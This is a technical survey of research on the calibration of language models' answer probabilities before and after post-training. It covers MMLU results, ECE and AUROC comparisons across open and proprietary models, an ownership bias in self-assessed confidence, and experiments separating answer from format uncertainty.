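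OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the same comparison on a much more capable model. On a subset of MMLU, the pre-trained GPT-4's confidence closely matched its chance of being right, but the match was significantly worse after post-training. The report plots results only from before and after post-training, so it does not identify which stage caused the decline.

The GPT-4 plots use the probabilities of all four letters, which makes errors in the MSP look smaller than they are. Suppose a model always gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.90, splits the rest equally among the other three letters, and is right 70% of the time. The error for the chosen letter is 0.20. If the other three letters are correct equally often, each has a probability of 0.033 and is correct 10% of the time, an error of 0.067. The average error across the four letters is 0.10, half the error in the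 MSP. Kadavath and colleagues also drew their curves from all options, but they calculated the ECE from the top option alone, which they note gives a larger value.

### Six open model pairs on MMLU

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, later releases did not continue the practice of the GPT-4 report, so newer evidence comes mostly from models with public weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, using a smaller and a larger pair from each of three families: Llama 3.1 (Meta), Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Gemma 3 (Google). They tested whether the damage comes from the post-training or from the chat template, the markers that separate a user's messages from the assistant's replies, because earlier comparisons had changed both at once.

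They therefore used three conditions. In the first, the base model received a plain prompt with the question, the options and the word "Answer:". In the second, the post-trained model received the same prompt. In the third, the post-trained model received the question as a user's message, and its reply was pre-filled with "Answer:" so that it could not open with a word such as "Certainly". Each table cell lists the three results in that order.

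| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 / 68.8 / 69.1 | 0.066 / 0.118 / 0.167 | 0.171 / 0.189 / 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 / 78.6 / 79.3 | 0.057 / 0.080 / 0.109 | 0.123 / 0.141 / 0.143 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 / 69.8 / 73.0 | 0.043 / 0.240 / 0.242 | 0.171 / 0.239 / 0.246 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 / 82.1 / 83.2 | 0.040 / 0.113 / 0.137 | 0.114 / 0.128 / 0.143 |
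| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 / 57.0 / 58.1 | 0.062 / 0.384 / 0.421 | 0.197 / 0.381 / 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 / 74.4 / 74.5 | 0.103 / 0.223 / 0.245 | 0.142 / 0.226 / 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and the template raised it by another 1.1. The training raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points and the template raised it by 2.7, for a total of 15.8 (0.158 on the table's scale).

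Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that training is the main cause and that the template makes the problem worse. This is clearly true of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In Qwen3 4B, the template accounted for only 0.002 of the total rise of 0.199. But in the two Llama models, it accounted for about half of a much smaller rise (0.049 of 0.100 in the 8B model and 0.029 of 0.052 in the 70B model). The template condition also slightly changed the wording of the instruction, which may explain some of its effect.

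The number of questions was probably small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, as expected if most runs used 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, because the share of right answers in each bin fluctuates. Five of the six base models are close to that level, with an ECE between 0.04 and 0.07. The small sample also makes the template's effect on any single model uncertain, though the effect has the same sign in all six. The rises in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models are too large to be due to chance.

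### What the ECE values measure

According to the paper's text, the ECE and the Brier score cover all four letters, but the values for Gemma 3 4B are too high for that. A question's average squared error over four letters is at most 0.19 when the top option is right (reached if every letter has a probability of 0.25) and at most 0.50 when it is wrong (reached if one wrong letter has all the probability). With an accuracy of 58.1%, the Brier score could not exceed 0.32, but the table gives 0.416.

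The table's ECE of 0.421 and Brier score of 0.416 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B were probably calculated from the probability of the chosen letter alone, which is the MSP. A model that always gave its choice a probability of 1 and was right 58.1% of the time would score 0.419 on both measures. If so, the post-trained model gives almost all the probability to its chosen answer on every question, although it gets about two in five wrong.

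### Does the damage shrink in larger models?

In all three families, ECE rose less in the larger model. From the base model to the chat model with its template, it rose by 0.05 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.10 in Llama 3.1 8B. The rise was 0.10 in the larger Qwen3 model and 0.20 in the smaller one, and 0.14 in the larger Gemma 3 model and 0.36 in the smaller one. Post-training may therefore harm calibration less in larger models.

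There is a simpler explanation for much of this. An MSP cannot exceed 1, so a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. The average MSP is a mixture of the MSPs of right and wrong answers, and the right answers cannot average more than 1. With accuracy $a$ and average MSP $m$, the average MSP of the wrong answers, $w$, therefore satisfies

$$w\ \ge\ \frac{m-a}{1-a}$$

If a model is overconfident at every level, $m-a$ is its ECE for the chosen letter, and the bound is the ECE divided by the error rate. For the six chat models with their templates, the bound is 0.54 and 0.53 for the smaller and larger Llama 3.1, 0.89 and 0.82 for Qwen3, and about 1 and 0.96 for Gemma 3. It is only slightly lower for the larger model in each family, and it varies far more between families than between sizes. Gemma 3 27B has a much lower ECE than Gemma 3 4B mainly because it makes fewer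 mistakes, and its average MSP on those mistakes is still at least about 0.96.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives a second set of pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The last column below shows the same division for its results.

| Model | Accuracy, base / chat (%) | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Chat ECE ÷ error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
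| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 / 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 / 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 / 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 / 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 / 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 / 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 / 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The rise in ECE shrinks with size in Gemma 3 from 4 billion parameters upwards, but not in Qwen2.5, where the smallest model has the smallest rise. The ratio in the last column tends to grow with size in both families. If anything, larger chat models in this test assigned higher probabilities to their wrong answers. Since post-training hardly changed the accuracy of most of these models, the change in ECE comes almost entirely from changes in the probabilities.

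In the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022, calibration improved with size. There is little sign of this on exam questions in the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 base models. For example, the Gemma 3 4B base model has an ECE of 0.02, lower than the 27B version's 0.04. This agrees with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that even very small base models were well calibrated on open-ended questions.

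### Confidence in an answer placed in the model's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next tested whether miscalibration disappears when a model is asked directly how sure it is. The first of their three methods, P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, asks the model to judge a proposed answer and takes the probability of the token for "true". The second asks for a percentage, and the third for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They used each of the four options in turn as the proposed answer.

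Every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model under all three methods when prompted with its template. With P(True), the average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the chat models. The other two methods were poorly calibrated even in the base models, and their average ECE rose from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages and from 0.34 to 0.50 for phrases.

Neither of the two secondary findings from the letter probabilities holds up well with P(True). The template lowered the ECE in three of the six post-trained models and raised it in the other three. The larger model's ECE rose more than the smaller one's in Llama 3.1 (0.09 against 0.04) and slightly more in Qwen3 (0.06 against 0.05). Only Gemma 3 kept the earlier pattern, in which the larger model's ECE rose less (0.28 against 0.63).

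Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then varied who appeared to have given the answer. They placed the same answer to the same question either in the assistant's reply, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's reply in all six models and with all three methods, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. They call this an ownership bias. Most of the differences were statistically significant.

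The extra confidence was unwarranted, since the ECE also rose, by an average of 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26. Only one of the four options in each question can be right, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message, depending on the method, and 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's reply.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found the effect outside multiple choice, on grade-school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, a proprietary OpenAI model, where moving the answer into the assistant's reply raised confidence by 8 points when measured with P(True) and by 22 points when measured with phrases.

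The researchers suggest that a model takes an answer in its own turn as a sign that it must have been confident, since otherwise it would have written something else. The experiment cannot fully test this explanation, because they placed all four options in the assistant's reply, including three that the model would not have chosen. It does show that the position of an answer changes the model's confidence in it.

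Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, should produce the opposite result by making a model more confident in an answer that the user has proposed.

The finding suggests that users can easily improve a chat model's confidence estimates by putting its answer into a user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the resulting calibration as comparable to that of base models, but on P(True) the average improvement of 0.10 is only about half of the 0.19 gap between base and chat models.

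The ownership bias does not explain the inflated MSP. The MSP is the probability the model assigns to the answer letter before writing it, so no earlier answer of its own could inflate it. The table also shows most of the damage in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 without a chat template, when the prompt has no assistant turn.

### Tests with different questions and formats

Other comparisons on exam questions show a change in the same direction. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) plots the calibration of several open models on MMLU with and without instruction tuning. The tuned models were visibly overconfident, although their developers had used different instruction datasets. The paper treats this as a problem of unfamiliar data, since exams differ from the example replies in SFT. That would explain how SFT alone could worsen calibration, before any training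 on human preferences.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports more mixed results. On a question set with comparable human data, the probability of the chosen option was well calibrated in most models. The exceptions were the instruction-tuned versions of every Llama 2 and Mistral model in the test, which the paper describes as "actively anti-calibrated". If the term means that accuracy fell as confidence rose, these models' probabilities were unreliable both as estimates of accuracy and for ranking answers by likely correctness. On MMLU, calibration was lower but still substantial across the models. On open-ended questions, some measures of uncertainty were better calibrated after instruction tuning.

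The clearest counterexamples come from classifying user requests rather than answering exam questions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested whether models can name the purpose of a request, such as setting an alarm. The models wrote the category as free text, and the confidence score came from the probabilities of the whole answer. ECE was higher after instruction tuning in five of the eight base–chat pairs and lower in three: Qwen2.5 3B (0.220 to 0.085), Qwen2.5 7B (0.173 to 0.066) and Llama 3.1 8B (0.396 to 0.329).

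Both of these Qwen2.5 models appear in the MMLU-Pro table above, where instruction tuning raised their ECE roughly tenfold. The results differ mostly because of the base models, whose ECE was 0.04 and 0.06 on MMLU-Pro but 0.22 and 0.17 on intent classification, which left much more room to improve on the second task. The format is a likely reason. A base model's training data contains many exam questions followed by a letter, but few texts in which a category name follows a user's request. Without solved examples, the model may continue such a request in many other ways. Post-training teaches it to give the kind of answer requested, which can improve the match between probability and accuracy even if the training also makes the model overconfident.

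*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* describes the loss of calibration as an apparently inherent side effect of current instruction tuning. That fits the paper's exam results but is too broad as a general claim. It is safer to say that instruction tuning makes the answer probabilities of current open models overconfident on exam questions, on which their base models are well calibrated.

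### Right answers against wrong ones

The calibration results do not settle whether post-training makes the MSP a worse filter. The Brier score is sensitive to ranking, but a rise in it may come entirely from worse calibration. The calibrated base model in the earlier example has an MSP of 0.60 on half the questions and 0.90 on the other half. Post-training could give its top answers an equal reward advantage of $2\beta$, or it could set the MSP to 0.97 on every question. Neither change alters the chosen answers, so accuracy stays at 75%.

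| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: MSP of 0.60 or 0.90 | 0 | 0.17 | 70% |
| Equal reward advantage: 0.917 or 0.985 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 70% |
| MSP always 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 50% |

With their templates, the six chat models averaged an ECE of 0.22 and a Brier score of 0.23. Both kinds of post-training in this example would produce similar numbers, although one of them destroys the ranking that the other leaves intact.

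In their experiment on ownership, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted confidence separately for right and wrong answers and saw no clear distinction. But those scores came from asking about each of the four options in turn, and the plot combined all six models. Combining models can hide a separation between right and wrong answers within each one if some models give higher scores overall than others. Calculating an AUROC for each model would avoid this problem.

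Few researchers have published an AUROC for both the base and post-trained versions of a model. Plaut and colleagues measured AUROC on answer letters, but only in chat models. The two paired results below concern short written answers and programs, so they are indirect evidence about the MSP of an answer letter.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compares one such pair, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, on short factual questions. A score based on the log-probability of the generated answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 84.7% for the base model and 83.3% for the instruction-tuned model. Another measure of separation, which allows the scores of right and wrong answers to have different spreads, was also higher for the base model, at 1.47 against 1.35.

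A loss of 1.4 percentage points would hardly matter to someone using the score as a filter. It is also less than half the gap between two chat models in the same test, Mistral 7B with an AUROC of 79.2% and Gemma 2 9B with 76.0%. With only one pair of base and chat models, however, the result may reflect Meta's recipe for Llama 3 more than post-training in general.

Computer programs are a harsher test because they are long and one wrong token can make them fail. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of two coding models, OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder, on a set of short Python tasks. After instruction tuning, both models' confidence rose by a comparable amount on programs that failed and programs that passed. Such a shift harms calibration but has little effect on how well confidence ranks passing programs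 above failing ones.

The paper calculated the change in AUROC between the two versions of each model and resampled the tasks to obtain 95% confidence intervals. The intervals gave no evidence of a systematic change in how well the scores separated passing from failing programs. DeepSeek-Coder's ranking improved from an AUROC below 50%, meaning the base version tended to be more certain of failing programs than of passing ones, to about 57% in the tuned version. This shows that ranking can improve while overconfidence worsens, but not that the model's certainty is a usable guide to working code, because 57% is still a failure under the rough grading that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed.

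Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar separation within base models. When a model judged its own sampled answers with P(True), adding more solved examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and did little to improve AUROC.

Post-training usually changes a model's accuracy, which complicates comparisons of AUROC within a pair. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calculated the AUROC of option probabilities for a range of models on five multiple-choice tasks, including questions from MMLU, and found a correlation of 0.84 between AUROC and accuracy. The three Llama versions tested were an exception on one reading-comprehension task, where they had low accuracy but a high AUROC. The chat version of Gemma 3 4B answers 58% of questions correctly and the base version 49%, so some rise in AUROC might accompany the higher accuracy even if post-training had made the probabilities themselves less informative.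 The two versions also choose different answers to some questions, so their AUROCs are calculated from different sets of right and wrong answers. A cleaner test would compare the two models' probabilities only on questions where they choose the same letter.

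## Fifteen chat models compared with one another

Comparing chat models with one another can show whether the MSP works as a filter in finished chat models and whether it works better in the more accurate ones, but it cannot isolate the effect of post-training. *Softmax Probabilities (Mostly) Predict Large Language Model Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested ten open models. In the six most accurate, the MSP separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 59 of 60 tests. By March 2025 Plaut and colleagues had extended the study to fifteen chat models under its present title, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it later that year.

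### Models, questions and procedure

Thirteen of the models have public weights: Falcon in two sizes, six versions of Llama, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, SOLAR 10.7B, and Yi in two sizes. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Plaut and colleagues picked the open models by leaderboard results and downloads, so the sample reflects what was popular in 2023 and 2024 and is not a random draw of training methods.

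The questions came from all five multiple-choice sets on the original leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most likely continuation of a short text, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two names fits a gap in a sentence. The other two sets were MMLU and TruthfulQA. Plaut and colleagues drew 6,000 random questions from each of the three largest sets and used all 2,590 from ARC-Challenge and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Every model answered each question with two phrasings of the instruction and no solved examples, for a total of 642,210 prompts.

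To save memory, they compressed the open models to 4 bits per weight. Earlier work had found that this compression preserves performance, but it could still change the answer probabilities even if accuracy stayed the same. They counted replies with no recognisable answer letter as wrong and gave them an MSP of zero, which affected only 0.4% of replies.

The calibration error and AUROC figures are unweighted averages of values calculated separately for every combination of model, question set and phrasing. TruthfulQA therefore counts as much as MMLU, although it has far fewer questions. The table lists twelve of the fifteen models in order of accuracy and gives calibration error in percentage points.

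| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC, MSP (%) | AUROC, Max Logit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4 | 7.8 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
| Yi 6B | 53.0 | 19.5 | 66.6 | 60.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 38.4 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.1 | 32.2 | 69.3 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 12.5 | 72.7 | 67.1 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1 | 25.5 | 59.7 | 65.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5 | 22.1 | 75.6 | – |
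| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 29.8 | 60.2 | 61.2 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1 | 11.5 | 63.8 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4 | 22.4 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 9.2 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 16.7 | 84.2 | – |

### Overconfidence in most of the models

Most of the models' calibration curves lie well below the diagonal. A model typically had an MSP above 0.95 even in bins where only 60% of its answers were right. A user who accepted only answers with an MSP above 0.95, expecting at most 5% of them to be wrong, would see many more errors than that.

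Falcon 7B has the lowest calibration error of the fifteen models, but it was mostly guessing. It got about a quarter of the questions right on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, and half on WinoGrande, which has only two options. Its calibration error is low because its probabilities were low too. With an accuracy of 29.4% and a calibration error of 7.8 points, its mean MSP cannot have been above 37.2%. Its AUROC of 52.5% is close to chance, so it resembles the earlier example of a model whose MSP is always 0.7.

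The calibration errors of GPT-4o and Llama 3.0 70B are oddly high. If a model is overconfident at every level and its ten bins hold equal numbers of answers, as intended, its calibration error is its mean MSP minus its accuracy, which can't exceed its share of wrong answers. But GPT-4o got 13.4% of the questions wrong and has a calibration error of 16.7 points, and Llama 3.0 70B got 21.6% wrong and has a calibration error of 22.4 points. Either both models were underconfident on some answers, or so many of their MSPs tied at 1 that the bins came out unequal. Unequal bins would give too much weight to the less confident answers and probably make the calibration error of the most accurate models look too large.

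### How well the MSP separates right from wrong answers

The calibration curves generally rise from left to right, so answers with a higher MSP were right more often. As Plaut and colleagues point out, this already makes it unsurprising that the MSP predicts correctness. They tested it formally with the Mann–Whitney U test, which asks whether one group of numbers tends to be larger than another. Its statistic is the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs of a right and a wrong answer. For large samples without ties, the test compares the AUROC with chance as follows:

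$$z=\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5}{\sqrt{(n_R+n_W+1)/(12\,n_R\,n_W)}}$$

They ran the test 280 times, once for each combination of model, question set, phrasing and score (MSP or Max Logit), leaving out Max Logit for the OpenAI models. With so many tests, a few would look significant by chance. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 280 to get 0.00018, and then used the stricter threshold of 0.0001.

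According to the paper's text, the AUROC was significantly better than chance in 233 of the 280 tests, but the counts in its main table add up to 241. Most of the nonsignificant results came from the Falcon and Llama 2 models. Without those models, 197 of 200 tests were significant.

These counts show that the signal exists but not that it is useful. With 6,000 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the denominator in the formula is 0.0076, so even an AUROC of 53% is significant at the 0.0001 level. That is a failing AUROC on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough grading scale. On the same scale, three of the fifteen models have a good average AUROC (GPT-4o and the 70B versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1), three are fair, five are poor and four fail. SOLAR 10.7B fails even though its AUROC was significant in nine of its ten MSP tests.

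The Max Logit had a lower AUROC than the MSP in ten of the thirteen open models, with an average of 63% compared with 66%. The gap was largest in Llama 3.1 70B, where the Max Logit's AUROC was 67.4% and the MSP's was 83.3%. In that model, the top option's lead over the others evidently predicts correctness much better than its logit alone does.

The Max Logit did better than the MSP in SOLAR, Mixtral and Yi 34B, the three models whose MSP has an unusually low AUROC for their accuracy. The softmax seems to discard useful information in these models. Very strong sharpening could be the cause, by pushing the MSPs so close to 1 that rounding hides the differences between them. This might apply to SOLAR and Mixtral, which were badly overconfident, but it fits Yi 34B less well because its calibration error is among the lowest.

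### Accuracy goes with AUROC but not with calibration error

The main result is that, across the fifteen models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with the AUROC of the MSP (p < 0.001) but only −0.07 with calibration error (p = 0.81). Across the thirteen open models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.87 with the AUROC of the Max Logit. Plaut and colleagues found the same contrast for the MSP when they changed the prompt or how they scored replies. They conclude that, as long as developers keep fine-tuning models in the current way, the MSPs of better models will predict correctness better but will be no better calibrated.

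The correlation of 0.81 is close to the 0.84 that *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found for another group of models. Plaut and colleagues interpret the 0.81 correlation to mean that the information the MSP carries about uncertainty becomes more refined as models improve. But AUROC can rise with accuracy even if that information does not become more refined.

Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a high MSP when it knows and a low one when it guesses. Every known answer then ranks above every wrong one, but a lucky guess only ties with the wrong guesses. With $m$ options, blind guessing produces one lucky guess for every $m-1$ wrong ones, so at an accuracy of $a$ the lucky guesses make up a share $(1-a)/((m-1)a)$ of the right answers. Since ties count half,

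$$\mathrm{AUROC}=1-\frac{1-a}{2(m-1)\,a}$$

With four options, the AUROC is 75% at an accuracy of 40%, 89% at 60% and 96% at 80%. The MSP itself does not improve, since it distinguishes knowledge from guessing perfectly at every accuracy. The AUROC rises only because lucky guesses make up a smaller share of a more accurate model's right answers.

A user still benefits, because a filter works better when fewer right answers are lucky guesses. The point matters for explaining the trend, and so for judging how far to extend it. All fifteen models fall below the value this formula gives, some of them far below, because real models also assign high probability to some wrong answers and low probability to some right ones.

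The same arithmetic partly explains the low AUROCs on WinoGrande. The AUROC averaged over the models' individual results is 59% on WinoGrande and between 68% and 74% on the other four sets. (The paper's summary table gives slightly lower averages, with 57.9% for WinoGrande.) Plaut and colleagues suspect that the questions are designed to mislead. In one, Neil tells Craig that he has to look after a child because one of them did it last time, and even a human reader may hesitate over who is meant. They also observe that accuracy on WinoGrande is similar to accuracy on the other sets, so WinoGrande does not seem harder in general.

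However, blind guessing gets 50% on WinoGrande, compared with 25% on a set with four options. Eight of the fifteen models scored below 60% and so were mostly guessing. At an accuracy of 60%, the formula gives an AUROC of 67% with two options and 89% with four. The three models that scored above 70% had AUROCs of 74% to 78%. Guessing does not explain Yi 34B's AUROC of 49%, though, because its accuracy of 67.5% on WinoGrande would allow an AUROC of 76%.

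### How much the correlations depend on a few models

Fifteen models is a small sample for a correlation, and the models are not independent. Plaut and colleagues count six series, or eight on a looser definition. Models in one series share much of their data and training method, but the p-values treat every model as a separate observation and so overstate the evidence. Recalculating the correlations for parts of the sample shows how much they depend on which models are included.

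| Models included | Number | Accuracy and AUROC of the MSP | Accuracy and calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| Without Falcon | 13 | 0.73 | −0.56 |
| Without Falcon and Llama 2 | 11 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Llama and OpenAI only | 8 | 0.99 | −0.69 |
| Mistral, Mixtral, SOLAR and Yi only | 5 | −0.75 | −0.31 |

The study found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, largely because the two Falcon models had low values of both. Among the other thirteen models, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated, but the evidence is weak (p ≈ 0.05). If the Llama 2 models are also excluded, the correlation is −0.43, which could easily be chance with only eleven models. Higher accuracy would also reduce calibration error somewhat by itself, since fewer mistakes leave less room for overconfidence. For all fifteen models, the 95% confidence interval for the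 correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.46, so the study did not detect a correlation but could not rule one out.

Comparing models within a series gives better support for the claim about calibration. Llama 2 70B is 18 points more accurate than Llama 2 7B, but both have a calibration error of 32.2. Llama 3.0 70B is 20 points more accurate than Llama 3.0 8B, and their calibration errors are 22.4 and 22.5. Between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, calibration error fell by 10 points in the 8B model and 13 in the 70B model, while accuracy rose by only 4 and 2 points. Some change in Meta's training or data affected calibration more than a roughly ninefold increase in size did. In the paired comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, post-training also raised ECE least in the Llama 3.1 series, and it raised ECE less in the larger model of each pair.

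The correlation between accuracy and AUROC remains when Falcon and Llama 2 are removed, but it comes from the Llama and OpenAI models, among which it is almost perfect. Among the five Mistral AI, SOLAR and Yi models it is negative, though five points are too few to establish a trend. These groups were chosen after the results were known, which exaggerates the contrast between them. Still, they show that accuracy alone does not determine how well the MSP works.

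SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo show this most clearly. They have almost the same accuracy, 67.1% and 67.5%, but AUROCs of 59.7% and 75.6%. On HellaSwag, SOLAR was more accurate (79.2% against 72.7%) but had a lower AUROC (63.5% against 77.0%). Someone choosing a model whose errors are easier to detect would pick GPT-3.5 Turbo, but could not tell this from the accuracy figures. It is unclear from Plaut and colleagues' data whether the difference comes from pre-training, post-training or the way the models were run.

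Model size predicts AUROC less well than accuracy does. Excluding the OpenAI models, whose sizes are unknown, the correlation between parameter count and AUROC is 0.57 for the MSP (p = 0.04) and 0.36 for the Max Logit (p = 0.23). Neither correlation is significant at the threshold of about 0.006 that Plaut and colleagues set for comparisons between models. They suggest that extra parameters help mainly by making a model more capable overall. This fits the results for Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 2 70B, which have nearly equal accuracy (58.5% and 58.1%) and similar AUROCs (71.3% and 69.3%), although the second is about nine times the size of the first.

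Within the Falcon and Llama series, the larger model always had the higher AUROC, by 7 to 12 points. AUROC was lower for the larger model in Yi (66.6% for 6B, 63.8% for 34B) and lower for Mixtral (60.2%) than for Mistral 7B (64.2%).

The Yi reversal is uncertain, because Plaut and colleagues reported 66.8% for Yi 6B and 67.5% for Yi 34B in an October 2024 draft covering fourteen models. The fall from Mistral 7B to Mixtral appears in both versions, and in the fifteen-model results it occurs on all five question sets. However, Mixtral combines several expert networks, so it differs from Mistral 7B in design as well as size.

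Plaut and colleagues suggest that both cross-model results may extend to future models. Within a series like Llama, a more accurate successor will probably have an MSP that is a better filter, as measured by AUROC, but a more accurate model from a different developer may not, as Mixtral and SOLAR show. The gains in AUROC should also be modest for the most accurate models. A straight line fitted to the fifteen models rises by about half a point of AUROC per point of accuracy, which gives a model with 95% accuracy an AUROC of about 85%, hardly more than GPT-4o's 84.2%. The prediction that calibration will not improve is much less secure, because the near-zero correlation between accuracy and calibration depends largely on two weak models from 2023.

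### Distorted or erased

Plaut and colleagues compare their results with those of Kadavath and colleagues, who had found good calibration in Anthropic's base models. They infer from this comparison that fine-tuning harms calibration and distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

The second part of this inference is sound for most of the models, if "erase" means removing all the information. Llama 3.1 70B could not have an AUROC of 83% if no information remained. But "distort" could mean anything from a harmless rescaling to the loss of most of the signal. SOLAR has an AUROC of 59.7%, and its base version's might have been much higher or just as low.

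In their March 2025 text, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments included no base models and so do not determine the effect of fine-tuning. They had tried to test some, but many did not reply in the required format despite considerable work on the prompts. They guessed that Anthropic's base models followed the format more reliably.

If those base models had been included, any that often missed the answer format would have looked better calibrated and easier to filter than they are. A reply without an answer letter counts as wrong with an MSP of zero, which is perfect calibration for that question and makes the error easy to spot. The chat models gave too few such replies to affect the results.

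## Experiments that vary the training

Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then some form of preference training, so comparing the final model with its base model cannot show which stage raised its answer probabilities. Some developers release a checkpoint from each stage, so researchers can test every checkpoint on the same questions. Other researchers run the training themselves and change only the data or the loss.

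### Uncertainty about the answer and about the format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, did both. A model may give its top letter a low probability because it is uncertain which option is right. It may also do so because it might open its reply with something other than a letter, such as "Let's think step by step". He and colleagues call these answer uncertainty and format uncertainty. They assume that every reply $y$ to a question $x$ has exactly one format $F$, so its probability is a product:

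$$P(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x,F)\,P(F\mid x),\qquad P(F\mid x)=\sum_{y'\in\mathcal Y_F}P(y'\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal Y_F$ is the set of replies in format $F$, $P(y\mid x,F)$ represents answer uncertainty, and $P(F\mid x)$ represents format uncertainty. For the top letter, $P(y\mid x,F)$ is its probability renormalised over the four letters, and $P(F\mid x)$ is the total probability of those letters.

He and colleagues also used the prompt to separate the factors. They labelled the options "(A)" to "(D)" and ended the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the natural next token was a letter. The probability of the bracket, measured when the prompt stops just before it, estimates the format factor, because replies in other formats almost never begin with a bracket.

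One study compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with the Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat chat models built on them, using seven sets of questions. With plain letters and no solved examples, the base models were underconfident on MMLU because they gave the letters little total probability. With five solved examples, they learned the format and their MSPs were well calibrated. Every chat model had a higher average ECE than its base model, and solved examples changed its format but hardly improved its calibration. The chat models' overconfidence therefore came from the answer factor.

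### Training the two uncertainties separately

He and colleagues then tried to produce the overconfidence. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama base model on an artificial task of picking the option that contained a particular English word. The base model already chose correctly 70% of the time.

In the SFT versions, the loss covered only the opening bracket, only the letter, or both. In the DPO versions, the preferred and rejected replies differed only in format ("(A)" against "It's (A)"), only in the letter, or in both. The table gives each version's accuracy on the artificial task and its confidence on MMLU, which was not used in training.

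| Training | What it targets | Accuracy on the word task (%) | Confidence on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.3 | – |
| SFT | Format | 63.5 | Close to the base model with five examples |
| SFT | Letter | 100.0 | Too high |
| SFT | Both | 100.0 | Too high |
| DPO | Format | 95.8 | Close to the base model with five examples |
| DPO | Letter | 100.0 | Too high, the worst of the six |
| DPO | Both | 99.95 | Too high |

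He and colleagues conclude that overconfidence arises mainly when training changes the answer factor, and that ordinary post-training changes both factors without controlling either. The SFT results support this well, because the loss in the format version was never computed on an answer letter. The DPO format version separates the two factors less cleanly. Its accuracy on the word task rose from 70% to 96%, so training did change which letters the model chose, yet the model stayed calibrated on MMLU.

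The results may be due to the artificial task having certain answers, which means the log loss is lowest when the model gives the right letter a probability of 1. That confidence is correct for that task, which the model learned to solve perfectly, but the model carried it over to exam questions that it often gets wrong. SFT can therefore cause overconfidence even though it uses the same loss as pre-training.

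These runs used one model from 2023 and trained it directly on answer letters. Real chat data consist mostly of free text, where nobody knows how to adjust the format without changing the answers. He et al. therefore call their schemes a proof of concept.

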